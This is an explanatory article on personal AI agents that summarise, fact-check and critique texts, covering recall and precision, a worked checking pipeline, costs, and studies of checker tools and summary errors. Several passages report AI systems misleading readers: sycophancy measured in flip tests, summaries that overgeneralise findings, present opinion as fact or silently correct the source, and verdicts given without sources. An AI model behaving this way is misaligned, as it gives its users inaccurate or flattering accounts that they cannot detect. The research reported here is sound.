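# Using personal AI agents to read, fact-check and critique texts for you

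## What does it mean to have an AI agent read and check a text for you?

People ask AI assistants to read an article, a scientific paper or a social media post and tell them what it says, whether it is true and whether its argument holds. An AI agent that does any of this for a person is a checker.

Checkers run on large language models (models, for short). A model is an AI system that learns from very large amounts of text to predict how a piece of writing continues, which lets it answer questions and follow instructions. On its own, it only turns text into more text. An agent is a model with tools and some freedom to choose its next step. For example, it can run a search, open a page, and search again if the page doesn't help. The most important tool for checking is retrieval, which means looking up outside sources during the check instead of relying on what the model learned in training.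 Without retrieval, a model can't confirm a report of something that happened last week.

### Reading, fact-checking and critique

A person can hand over three different jobs. Reading settles what the text says, fact-checking whether it is true, and critique whether the conclusion follows from the reasons. A short invented text shows how far apart the answers can lie:

> In May 2024 the town of Harwick cut the speed limit on Mill Road to 30 km/h. The road had 40 accidents in the twelve months before the change and 28 in the twelve months after. The lower limit has made Mill Road safer, and the town should extend it to every street.

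An accurate summary reports the new limit, the fall from 40 accidents to 28, and the recommendation. A poor one might report that accidents in the town fell by 30%, although the text gives figures for only one road. Even the accurate summary doesn't show whether any of it happened. Suppose a checker then looks up the police records and finds every fact in the text correct, including the date and both counts. But if roadworks closed Mill Road for four of the twelve months after the change, the road had 28 accidents in eight open months. That is 3.5 a month, compared with 3.3 a month before, so the figures give no reason to think the lower limit helped.

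A factual error can also leave the strength of an argument unchanged. If the true count were 27 and the author had miscopied it as 28, a fact-check would find the error, but the argument would be just as weak as before. The conclusion may still be true, since slower traffic could make Mill Road safer for reasons the text doesn't give.

A claim is a single statement that can be true or false, such as the count of 40 accidents. Premises are the claims given as reasons in an argument, and the conclusion is the claim they are meant to support. The Mill Road argument also needs an unstated premise, that nothing else about the road changed. An omission is the absence of something relevant, here the roadworks. A checker that goes through the text claim by claim can easily miss it, because no single claim about the accidents is false. The step from "after the change" to "because of the change" is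 a fallacy, a pattern of argument that looks convincing but does not support its conclusion.

People do make these requests separately. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) sorted 169,137 exchanges from March to May 2025 between users of the social media platform X and Grok, an AI assistant that any user can bring into a conversation by tagging it. Requests to verify something ("Is this true?") made up 17.8% of the exchanges, and requests to explain, summarise or translate content made up 4.4%. Another 12.5% fell under debate, with questions such as "Who is right?". Debate is the closest of the nine categories to critique, but it is not very close, because Grok can say who is right without examining anyone's argument. It is therefore hard to tell from this count how often people ask for an argument to be tested.

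### Flags, recall and precision

When a checker comments that a passage has a fault, that comment is a flag. A flag on a real fault is a true positive (TP), a flag on a passage with no fault is a false positive (FP), and a real fault without a flag is a false negative (FN). Two ratios describe how well the checker did:

- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of the real faults that the checker flags.
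- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of its flags that point to real faults.

If an article has 10 faults and a checker raises 8 flags, 6 of them correct, the checker's recall is 60% (6 of 10 faults found) and its precision is 75% (6 of 8 flags correct). Either number is easy to increase on its own. If the article has 200 sentences and each fault is in a different sentence, a checker that flags every sentence has 100% recall but 5% precision. A checker that raises only one flag, a correct one, has 100% precision but 10% recall.

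False flags are much easier for the user to detect than missed faults. If she has the time, she can check all 8 flags and find the 2 false ones, but the checker's answer gives her no sign of the 4 faults it missed. Measuring recall requires knowing beforehand where the faults are, so researchers often plant errors in a text and count how many a checker finds.

### The prospect

*Design Sketches* (December 2025), by the research organisation Forethought, gives the fullest description of what widespread checking might look like. It contains five proposals.

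"Community notes for everything" would extend X's existing system, in which users write notes that add context to misleading posts. X shows a note when people across the political spectrum find it helpful. Forethought imagines AI systems writing such notes on any web page. A classifier would predict whether a broad range of readers would find each note helpful, so that it could appear before readers had voted. Forethought guesses that one post takes about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one, and AI companies charge by the token). That cost between 1 and 10 cents at the time, which is trivial for anything with thousands of readers.

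"Rhetoric highlighting" comes closest to a personal checker. The software would split a text into its explicit and implied claims, fetch the relevant passages from the works it cites, look for faults such as selective quotation or buried assumptions, and choose which ones to underline and explain in one line. Someone who reads 30 pages an hour, with 20 sentences to a page, reads 600 sentences in that time. At five model calls per sentence and 1,000 tokens per call, checking them would take 3 million tokens, which Forethought estimated would cost at least $1 and perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars, depending on the model. That was too expensive for constant use, so Forethought suggested starting where the stakes are high, for instance with peer reviewers, legislative staff, or authors who want to catch their own mistakes.

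"Reliability tracking" checks a speaker's record. A tool would collect a public figure's past statements, sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises, and score whether the claims matched primary sources, the predictions came true and the promises were kept. Many public statements are too vague to score cleanly, and Forethought's best guess is to average over the plausible interpretations. Forethought also expects unreliable people to attack the ratings, possibly in court.

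The AI checker also needs to be tested, which is the purpose of "epistemic virtue evals". In a flip test, the tester gives a model two versions of a scenario that differ only in the organisation or ideology behind a position. If the model's judgement changes systematically, it is biased. Changing only the user's opinion reveals sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please its user. "Provenance tracing" would let a reader follow any claim back through its chain of citations to the original data, with a reliability score for each link. Forethought sees no obvious technical obstacle to this, but warns that errors could accumulate when one model's output feeds the next step, and that the system might be useful only at a large scale.

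Forethought expects most of the effect of AI checking to come from changed incentives, rather than from helping individuals through a bad article. In what it calls a high-honesty equilibrium, people who mislead in public usually get caught and suffer for it, so honesty is the best policy and most information is reliable. In a low-honesty equilibrium, lying is unremarkable and often benefits the liar. Easy checking might move a society from the second state towards the first.

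This hope depends on accurate flags, though. If a tool flagged careful writers about as often as careless ones, writers would gain nothing by being careful, and if it missed most deceptions, deceivers would have little to fear. The tools therefore need both decent precision and decent recall. They also need users, and Forethought concedes that most people will not care enough to seek them out, so it looks to platforms and browsers to build them in. *Design Sketches* deliberately leaves aside the ways AI could make matters worse.

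### The case against leaving it to professionals

Professional fact-checkers already do some of this work, but *A vision*, an essay by the software developer readwithai, criticises how they did it during the COVID-19 pandemic. It objects that they moved from hard facts towards interpretation, telling people which conclusions they could draw from data, and often supported a verdict with little more than a statement from a spokesperson for an "authoritative" organisation. It adds that such organisations find it hard to admit mistakes because their standing depends on being right. The essay rates Wikipedia more highly because it cites technical sources that anyone can open, though finding the passage that supports a given claim takes a lot of reading. It argues that AI tools that search many documents at once and answer questions about them would reduce that reading and let people judge for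 themselves. The essay relies on its author's impressions of one unusual period and doesn't count fact-checkers' errors. It also concedes that many people want to hand their thinking to someone they trust, and that fact-checkers remain useful as one source among several.

There is better evidence for a narrower complaint, that professional fact-checkers leave most doubts unanswered. Readers can make the mistake of believing something false or of rejecting something true, and fact-checkers mostly address the first mistake. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, cite a count in which 11% of articles on the American fact-checking site PolitiFact and 29% of those on its competitor Snopes gave a verdict of "True" or "Mostly True". They studied posts on X that users had asked Grok to verify in January and February 2026. Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 of these posts and judged 51.4% of those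 true. Grok's verdicts can be wrong, but when Wack and Warren had a model from the AI search company Perplexity judge a sample again, it agreed with 84% of the "true" verdicts and 80% of the "false" ones that it could resolve. Only 3.3% of all the posts users had asked about carried a visible community note. An AI checker can address whatever its user doubts, including the many claims that turn out to be true.

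Using an AI checker may not free readers from interpreters. Someone who accepts a verdict from a human fact-checker or an AI is epistemically dependent: they believe something because another party has the reasons for it, without having those reasons themselves. The tools in readwithai's essay avoid this only if they lead people to the sources and people read them. Wack and Warren found that only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches and the rest offered no evidence.

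### How common the practice is

About half of American adults used AI chatbots in February 2026, up from a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots*. Far fewer use them for news. In a Pew survey from August 2026, 15% of adults said they get news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier, and 65% said they never do (Haner, 2026, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*).

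Verification is harder to measure because surveys word the question differently. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 24% of 1,000 American adults surveyed in March 2026 said they use chatbots to fact-check something they saw online or heard from someone. The question was about informing oneself on politics, so it probably misses people who check health advice or product claims. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that, across 45 countries and territories, 34% of people who use chatbots for news have them summarise it and 33% ask them how reliable a source is. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) counted about 1.67 million English-language fact-check requests to Grok and Perplexity's bot on X between February and September 2025, or 7.6% of everything people asked the two bots. Wack and Warren cite a revised count of about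 1.56 million.

Nearly all of these figures concern chatbots, and fewer people use full agents. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that, in a nine-country survey, 67% of respondents had not used an AI agent in the previous week and 14% had used one for a real task. But AI now does a good deal of reading for people without being asked. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of American adults see AI search summaries at least sometimes.

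### Two worries

An AI checker can be wrong, and users notice some of its errors. Haner reports that 57% of the Americans who ever get news from chatbots told Pew they see inaccurate information there at least sometimes. Comparing checkers also reveals errors, without relying on users' impressions. Renault and colleagues found that when Grok and Perplexity's bot had both rated the same post, one rated it true and the other false in 13.6% of cases. At least one bot must have been wrong each time, unless the post was too vague to be true or false, and a user who had asked only one would not have seen the conflict.

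The other worry is that the user stops judging. Over-reliance means accepting a checker's verdict when it is wrong and the user could have noticed. People's reasons for using AI suggest how this might happen. In the survey that Simon describes, 64% named faster and easier answers as a main reason, and only 21% said that AI gives them more reliable information than other sources. Yet 75% of those who asked an AI factual questions trusted the answers. Looking up the sources behind a verdict takes time that the user hoped to save. Some people do look. Across 27 markets, the Reuters Institute found that 9% of respondents use chatbots for news and 4% of all respondents say they always or often click through to the original source, which is a little under half of the users.

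This worry remains even when people get good results with a checker. *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* (Conner-Simons) describes an MIT Media Lab study that followed 67 people for four weeks as they judged pairs of news headlines and images. When an AI chatbot helped them during a session, they were 21% more accurate at detecting fake news. That figure measures how well the person and the chatbot do together, so it could rise while the person's own skill declined.

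## How does a checker work through a text?

A chat model asked whether a pasted article is right may do all the work in one pass and return a single answer. Tools built for checking usually divide the work into steps. Forethought's sketch of rhetoric highlighting has five: split the text into claims, fetch sources, look for faults, rate how serious each fault is, and choose which to show. A checker that also reports whether claims are true has to give a verdict on each one after fetching the sources.

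This invented paragraph can go through the whole procedure:

> In September 2024 the town of Lindmoor banned phones in all six of its schools. The next year, according to the town's school report, average test scores rose by 8%. Banning phones makes children learn more. Every country should ban phones in schools.

### Splitting the text into claims

The model first lists what the paragraph asserts, including anything the author relies on without writing it down. Each item has to make sense on its own, because a later step may use it without the rest of the text. "The next year" therefore becomes 2025, and "average test scores" become those of Lindmoor's schools. The output could look like this:

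1. Lindmoor banned phones in all six of its schools in September 2024.
2. Average test scores in Lindmoor's schools rose by 8% between 2024 and 2025. (Source: the town's school report.)
3. The ban caused the rise. (Implied.)
4. Banning phones makes children learn more.
5. In every country, the benefits of a ban would outweigh its costs. (Implied.)
6. Every country should ban phones in schools. (Recommendation.)

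Forethought's related proposal for tracing where claims come from would also tag each claim as new or cited, and as a factual question or an opinion. These tags help the checker decide what to do next. It can open the source cited for the 8%, but it has to search for evidence of the ban, and it can't settle the recommendation by search alone. Any claim missing from the list goes unchecked. If the list omits the implied claim that the ban caused the rise, the checker will confirm that the date and percentage are roughly right but never test the causal claim, on which the argument depends.

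### Looking things up

The checker then opens the school report and searches for whatever else bears on the list. Suppose it finds the following, all of it invented:

- According to the council's minutes, the ban began in four schools in September 2024 and in the other two in January 2025.
- In the school report, the average score is 62.5 out of 100 for 2024 and 67.5 for 2025. A footnote mentions that the schools switched to a shorter test in 2025.
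- In neighbouring Eastbeck, which had no ban but switched to the same test, scores rose by 7%.

The school report is easy to find because the author names it. One of Forethought's ideas for a first product is a "cite-checker", a button that shows an author's statement next to the passage it cites so that the reader can see whether they match. Here they match, but the reader learns about the new test only by reading on to the footnote. Nothing in the paragraph points to Eastbeck, so the checker will find it only by searching for places without a ban. It has no reason to run that search unless the causal claim is on the list.

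### Judging each claim

With the sources in hand, the checker can give its verdicts:

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The ban began in all six schools in September 2024 | Two schools started in January 2025 | Partly wrong |
| Scores rose by 8% | 62.5 to 67.5 is a rise of 8% | Correct |
| The ban caused the rise | Scores rose by 7% in a town with no ban | Unsupported |
| Banning phones makes children learn more | The author offers only Lindmoor | Unsupported |
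| The benefits outweigh the costs everywhere | The author offers none | Unsupported |
| Every country should ban phones in schools | Depends on the claims above and on values | No verdict |

An unsupported claim can still be true. The ban may well have helped, but the paragraph gives no good reason to think so. A checker that can answer only "true" or "false" would have to mislabel the causal claim or leave it out.

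### Looking for faults of reasoning

After checking whether the claims are true, the checker compares them with each other to see whether the reasons support the conclusion. Forethought would train classifiers (models that sort passages into categories) to recognise faults such as logical fallacies, loaded language, insinuation, selective quotation, misrepresented citations, buried assumptions and misleading statistics. Another is the motte-and-bailey, in which an author makes a bold claim, retreats to a modest one when challenged, and later returns to the bold one. A simpler method is to list such faults in the instructions to a general-purpose model.

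Together with the factual error, the paragraph might now have seven candidate flags:

- "all six of its schools": two schools started four months later.
- "rose by 8%": the author leaves out the change of test.
- "makes children learn more": scores rose after the ban, which doesn't show that they rose because of it.
- "makes children learn more": there is no comparison with schools that allowed phones.
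- "Every country": the evidence comes from one town.
- "Every country should": the author doesn't consider what a ban would cost.
- "Every country should ban phones": the wording is sweeping.

Some of these are debatable, since the same pattern of argument can be sound in one setting and fallacious in another.

### Choosing which flags to show

Seven flags on four sentences are too many. The checker can rank them by imagining that the author corrects each fault and seeing what remains of the argument. If the author writes that two schools started in January, the recommendation is as strong as before, so that fault is minor. If the author allows for the new test by comparing Lindmoor with Eastbeck, the 8% shrinks to about one percentage point and the paragraph has almost no evidence left, so that fault is major. The jump from one town to every country is also a major fault.

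There is some evidence that it is worth estimating how serious each problem is. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAIReview, an open-source program that reviews scientific papers, with six models. Whichever model was used, papers with poor review scores, few citations or a rejection tended to get more major and moderate comments than highly regarded papers. The number of minor comments was a poor guide to a paper's quality.

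Next, the checker looks for duplicates. The omitted test, the step from "after" to "because" and the missing comparison all concern the same weakness, so it can merge them into one flag. It can drop the complaint about sweeping wording, which is a nitpick. The flag about costs is harder to decide on, because it is correct but nobody can weigh every cost of a policy in four sentences.

Readers do get annoyed by flags like that. Nguyen and colleagues put OpenAIReview online, running on Claude Opus 4.6, and had a model sort the 283 comments that users voted down by the likely reason. In 109 cases the comment pointed to something that was not a fault, in 49 it was trivial, and in 43 it demanded detail that the paper could reasonably leave out. Another 63 comments were correct but the author dismissed them, and 18 came from garbled text that the program had misread from the file. Users voted on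 only 2.5% of the comments they saw, and more of those votes were positive than negative, so the breakdown describes what irritated a small minority. It is still a good reason to drop the flag about costs. The reader of the phone-ban paragraph then sees this:

- Major, on "Banning phones makes children learn more": Lindmoor and Eastbeck both switched to a new test in 2025, and scores rose by 7% in Eastbeck, which had no ban.
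- Major, on "Every country": The only evidence comes from one town.
- Minor, on "all six of its schools": Two schools started in January 2025.

Forethought would also drop flags that are hard to explain clearly or that repeat an earlier point, and would let users hide whole categories. All this filtering raises precision but can lower recall, because some dropped flags will have been right. Nguyen and colleagues also tested two review systems that show only 5 to 10 comments per paper. Both generally found fewer planted errors than a model given one plain prompt, probably because their makers designed them to pick out the most important problems rather than list every fault.

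### How much of the text to read at once

For a long article, the builder also has to decide how much of the text to give the model when it checks a particular sentence. The cheapest option is to give it very little. *Announcing RoastMyPost* (Gooen, 2025) introduces an experimental tool for checking blog posts and research documents of roughly 200 to 10,000 words. RoastMyPost splits a post into chunks and checks them separately, which is fast because it can check many at once. It has separate checks for facts, fallacies, spelling, arithmetic, forecasts and links. The fact check looks claims up through Perplexity, while the link check is ordinary code that confirms a page exists but not that it supports the text. At the launch in December 2025, nearly all the other model calls went to Claude Sonnet 4.5. A final step processes the full post, deletes many of the comments and writes a summary.

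Early users praised the spelling check but found many of the other flags wrong. RoastMyPost repeatedly flagged one author's introduction for wild leaps that the second half of the post justified, though it also found a real technical error in the post. Similarly, if the phone-ban paragraph opened an article that went on to discuss trials in ten countries, a model given only the opening would wrongly flag the generalisation from one town.

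Other mistakes had different causes. One user quoted from a fictional scenario about an AI company, and the fact check treated the company as one the user believed to be real. RoastMyPost's maker acknowledged that the tool has trouble separating genuine claims from fiction. For the same user, the fallacy check wrongly flagged the models GPT-5 and Grok 4 as nonexistent. Both were already on the market, but to save money, the fallacy check doesn't search the web, and Sonnet 4.5's training data evidently didn't cover them. Searches can also stop too early. In one case, a brief search found little besides official denials, so the fact check marked as wrong a claim that its author had good reason to make. The maker agreed that a smarter agent would have kept looking.

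The maker called the fallacy check "overzealous" and scaled it back. He had chosen to have the tool flag too many errors rather than too few, and recommended using it to find passages worth a second look, not to reach verdicts. That can be a reasonable tradeoff for an author polishing a draft, but one user clicked through a series of flags and found almost none that called for an edit.

These reports come from a few volunteers, and newer models would avoid some of the mistakes. They wouldn't fix the problem with the introduction, because no model can take account of a justification it hasn't read. RoastMyPost's final step had the full post and still let such flags through, so adding the context only at the end is apparently not enough.

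ZeroPath's *OpenErrata*, a browser extension first released in February 2026, gives a model the full text rather than chunks. In a single agentic call, the model finds the claims, searches the web and attaches each verdict to the exact words it concerns. The developer chose this design because a claim's meaning often depends on the surrounding paragraphs. The extension then underlines incorrect claims in red on the page, including in posts on X, Substack newsletters and discussions on the forum LessWrong. It flags a claim only if there is concrete evidence against it, and ignores disputed claims, jokes and ambiguous wording.

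This rule protects precision but would do badly on the phone-ban paragraph. The extension would underline only "all six of its schools", because the other faults are unsupported claims rather than demonstrable errors. The reader would see only the least important fault and might assume the rest is sound.

A single pass can also miss factual errors. When the developer deleted the results for a post and ran the check again, the new run often found different errors, which were also valid. The extension saves its results and shows them to later visitors, so they won't see the errors the first run missed unless someone runs the check again. A model given the whole text may also fail to use all of it. One critic argued that a correction to a post about Japanese property law raised a point that the next sentence already covered. Another author responded to a correction by saying that a graph just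 below the disputed passage supported the claim, and that the model apparently couldn't see the graph.

OpenAIReview splits a paper into passages of roughly equal length and checks them in order. For each one, the model gets the neighbouring passages and a running summary of everything before them, which records definitions, notation, key equations, assumptions and claims. A separate model call updates the summary after each passage. This lets the model detect, for example, a symbol on page 9 that doesn't match its definition on page 2. The model works from a fixed list of things to look for, such as overstated claims and methods too vague to reproduce, and has instructions to check whether the surrounding text already resolves a concern. A final call merges comments about the same problem.

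The additional work improves recall. With GPT-5.5, in 2026, OpenAIReview caught 71.6% of planted errors, against 59.8% for the same model reading the whole paper in one pass. But the summary covers only what came earlier, so when the model checks an introduction, a justification ten pages later is in neither the summary nor the neighbouring passages. OpenAIReview tries to keep the model from wrongly flagging such claims as unsupported by telling it not to flag forward references, which works only if the author has signalled that the support comes later. A summary also leaves out details, so the model may be missing a qualification from page 2 when it checks page 9.

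A critic of OpenErrata proposed a more thorough method, in which one agent would list the statements, a separate agent would check each one with the whole text available, and another would review every comment before the reader saw it. This would address both the missing context and the thin coverage of a single pass, but it would take many more calls.

### What an hour of checking costs

Forethought's estimate for an hour's reading, at least $1 in December 2025, assumed 3 million tokens: five model calls of 1,000 tokens for each of 600 sentences. AI companies charge one price for input tokens, which the model reads, and a higher one for output tokens, which it writes. Forethought didn't specify a split. A checker reads more than it writes, so suppose that each call has 800 input tokens and 200 output tokens. An hour then takes 2.4 million input tokens and 0.6 million output tokens. At the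 late-2026 prices from OpenAI and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, that comes to:

| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost per hour of reading |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.54 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1 / $5 | $5.40 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 / $10 | $10.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $43.20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $54.00 |

The cheapest option now costs about half of Forethought's minimum, while the most capable models still cost tens of dollars. A model that writes long reasoning before each verdict would cost more. If all 3 million tokens were output, checking an hour's reading would cost $1.50 with GPT-6 Luna and $150 with GPT-6 Astra. RoastMyPost's maker reached similar figures using a different approach, guessing that a deep review by an agent running on a top model would cost $10 to $50 per 5,000 words, which is a little under half an hour's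 reading.

A cheap model may not be good enough, though. Nguyen and colleagues tested six models with the same program around each, and the weakest caught fewer than half as many planted errors as the strongest.

Forethought's figure also leaves out search fees. OpenAI charges $10 per 1,000 web searches, so one search per sentence adds $6 an hour, about eleven times the cost of GPT-6 Luna, and reading the results costs extra. RoastMyPost limits the number of fact-checks per post to keep these costs down, and its fallacy check doesn't use search.

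Including the full text as context in every call, on the other hand, has become cheap. If each sentence has 25 tokens, 600 sentences come to about 15,000 tokens, and including them in all 3,000 calls adds 45 million input tokens. This costs about $9, because Anthropic charges only $0.20 per million tokens for text that its system has stored from an earlier call. At the standard price of Claude Fable 5.2, it would cost $360. A builder who can afford Fable 5.2 therefore has little financial reason to check chunks without their context.

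Reading the text only once costs even less. With 15,000 tokens of input and, say, 10,000 of output, a single pass by Fable 5.2 costs 52 cents before any searches. Readers of the same article can also share the cost, as OpenErrata's users do when they see results that someone else has already paid for. Split among a thousand readers, even the $43 check costs about 4 cents each. Whoever checks a private document, such as a contract or an unpublished draft, pays the full cost.

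## What is lost when you read its summary instead of the text?

A summary is the easiest thing to ask a checker for, and many people now see summaries they never asked for. In the nine-country survey that Simon describes, 20% of respondents had seen a bullet-point AI news summary in the previous week. Few people seem to go on to the original. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

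Someone who reads only the summary can't compare it with the text, so she won't notice a fault if each sentence looks right. The summary may drop a qualification or state a finding about one group as if it held for everyone. It may also blend sources that disagree, present an opinion as fact, or emphasize different points than the author did.

### Missing qualifications

A summary can take its numbers from the source and still mislead by leaving one out. EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study of how AI assistants answer questions about the news, gives an example. The Belgian broadcaster VRT asked ChatGPT whether climate change was getting better. ChatGPT replied that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, which is 11%. Its source did count 219 events, but the scientists had enough information to investigate only 29 of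 them, and climate change had intensified 25 of those, or 86%.

Scientific papers are full of qualifications that a summary can drop. One trial found that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, summarised this by calling the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary omits the dose, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and adds a claim of safety that the trial's conclusion doesn't make.

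The example comes from *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025), which compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. The paper counted a conclusion as generalised if it described a whole category without any quantity ("parental warmth is protective"), reported a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. Of the 100 medical abstracts in the sample, 20 contained a generalised conclusion. The table shows the share of summaries of the same abstracts that did, for the six models tested in March 2025.

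| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request that also forbade inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Telling the model not to introduce inaccuracies usually made things worse, roughly doubling the odds of a generalised conclusion across the study. Peters and Chin-Yee tentatively suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may make them more likely, much as telling someone not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one. They also found that most of the newer models overgeneralised more than the older ones. They suggest this may be because the people who rate answers during training prefer confident, widely applicable ones, and models learn to supply them. Training doesn't have to have this effect, since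 the Claude summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts.

These percentages include many harmless statements, so they aren't rates of serious error. The measure is strict about grammar. If a paper reports that coffee "did not result in" more premature heartbeats and the summary has "does not significantly increase", that counts as a generalisation. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the evidence supported the broader version. But human writers did much better on the same measure. For 100 full-length medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with those that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest of medical research. The odds of a generalised conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries.

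### Opinions, merged sources and emphasis

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC looked at a wider range of faults. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant issue in 45% of them.

Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers. Gemini accounted for much of this, with significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers. A person who pastes in an article and asks for a summary avoids most of that problem, because the assistant doesn't have to find a source. The other categories are more relevant to her. Journalists found significant issues with accuracy in 20% of answers, missing context in 14%, and opinion presented as fact in 6%.

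A summary can omit who made a claim, so that an opinion reads as fact. Copilot told Czech Radio that NATO membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history. That was the judgement of a politician, Alexandr Vondra, in an interview Copilot used as its source. When Radio-Canada asked how President Trump had calculated his tariffs, Copilot gave the White House's explanation without mentioning that several economists had disputed it.

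The Finnish broadcaster Yle found that AI assistants often combined articles from different stages of a developing story into one misleading account. In one answer to the Dutch broadcaster NOS, Copilot named Francis as the current pope and also gave the date of his death.

A summary can shift a text's emphasis just by leaving something out. When asked about Chinese exports, Copilot drew on an article about a radio debate between two opposing views. Its answer included only one of the views and gave no sign that there had been a debate.

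There are reasons to discount the headline figure. The journalists were judging how AI companies used their own employers' work, and one of those employers, CBC/Radio-Canada, was suing OpenAI over copyright. The assistants were also improving quickly. In the BBC's part of the study, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37% in about six months, and the share that presented opinion as fact fell from 12% to 3%. The study tested ChatGPT on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash, both now long out of date. Nobody seems to have published a repeat, and Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 2025 figures in July 2026.

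### Tests on newer models

More recent models still make mistakes of this kind. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) compared human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. The sources included Chinese novels, scientific papers and EU laws. For each source, three annotators ranked the six summaries without knowing who or what had written them. They ranked the human summary above a given model's in 66% to 90% of cases.

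The annotators also rated the summaries from 1 to 5. Human summaries scored slightly higher for faithfulness and informativeness, by 0.17 to 0.51 points, while those by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher for coherence. Readers therefore can't tell from the prose that the AI summaries are less faithful. They may not suspect it anyway, since the EBU and BBC cite a survey in which just over a third of British adults said they completely trust AI to produce accurate summaries.

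Liu and colleagues also ran automated fact-checks on the summaries. Human writers scored slightly higher than the models when the checks used outside sources as evidence. When the checks used only the original text, all five models scored higher than the human writers on scientific papers, probably because people add background that the paper doesn't contain. Liu and colleagues prefer the first test because accurate background isn't an error, but the second is arguably better for a reader who wants to know what a particular paper claims.

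As a small demonstration, Liu and colleagues had each of five models write an abstract of their paper before its release, with instructions to keep quantities exact and add no claims. Every abstract contained at least one error, for a total of eight. Claude Opus 4.6 counted eight linguistic measures instead of seven. GPT-5.4 named Claude as the model closest to the human writers, but in the paper the closest is GPT-5.4. Kimi-K2.5 wrote that GPT and Claude were the most alike in style, a comparison the paper doesn't make. One paper is far too few to estimate an error rate, but someone who read only the abstracts would have had no reason to doubt any of these statements.

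Results from medical research are mixed. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested models on papers about microbes and cancer, and found that the leading ones rarely invented evidence and extracted it accurately enough for use in research reviews. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), summaries of clinical trials did less well, averaging 2.29 for factual accuracy and only 1.55 for avoiding unsupported claims on a scale from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). Those averages are rough, because a single annotator scored just 51 pairs of outputs. Part of the difference may come from the task, since a model writing a summary has to decide what matters and how to connect it, while a model extracting evidence looks for particular items that are either in the paper or not.

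A summary can also misrepresent a text by correcting its errors. Suppose an article dates the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1991 and the summary gives 1989. The reader now has the correct year but doesn't know that the article got it wrong, which she needs to know to decide whether to trust it. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) attributes this silent overriding of the source to alignment training, the stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour to be helpful and safe. The paper tests an instruction to report only what the document states, without judging whether it is true. The instruction sounds sensible but may backfire, as another sensible-sounding instruction did for Peters and Chin-Yee.

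### What readers learn from AI answers

Even a faithful summary may teach readers less than they could have learned by doing the work themselves. In *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, Melumad and Yun (2025) report seven experiments in which 10,462 participants learned about a topic from either a language model's answer or an ordinary web search. Those who used the model reported shallower knowledge, even when both groups had seen the same core facts. Melumad and Yun attribute this to the work of finding and combining sources, which a ready-made answer spares the reader.

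infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,501 people judged advice written by others who had used either a model or web search. Without knowing where the advice came from, they found that of the model users less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it. These ratings don't show whether the advice was correct.

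Participants in the experiments earned the same whether their advice was good or bad, and as PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* points out, people with a stake in the outcome might put in more effort. Melumad and Yun also compared a model's answer with a search across several websites, whereas someone who asks for a summary of an article would otherwise read that one article. The article's author has already found and combined the sources. If doing that work produces deeper knowledge, the reader of the article misses out on it too, and may lose less by switching to a summary than the experiments suggest.

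In *Beyond Search*, a study of web use outside the laboratory, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) found that using language models was associated with more individual exploration of the web. Curious people may simply do more of both, and visiting more sites doesn't necessarily mean learning more. Still, the finding is some evidence that people don't always stop reading at a summary.

### When a summary is enough

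Without a summary, people realistically wouldn't read most texts at all. A doctor who sees 40 new papers in her field each week may have time to read three. For the other 37, she can read a slightly overconfident summary or only the title.

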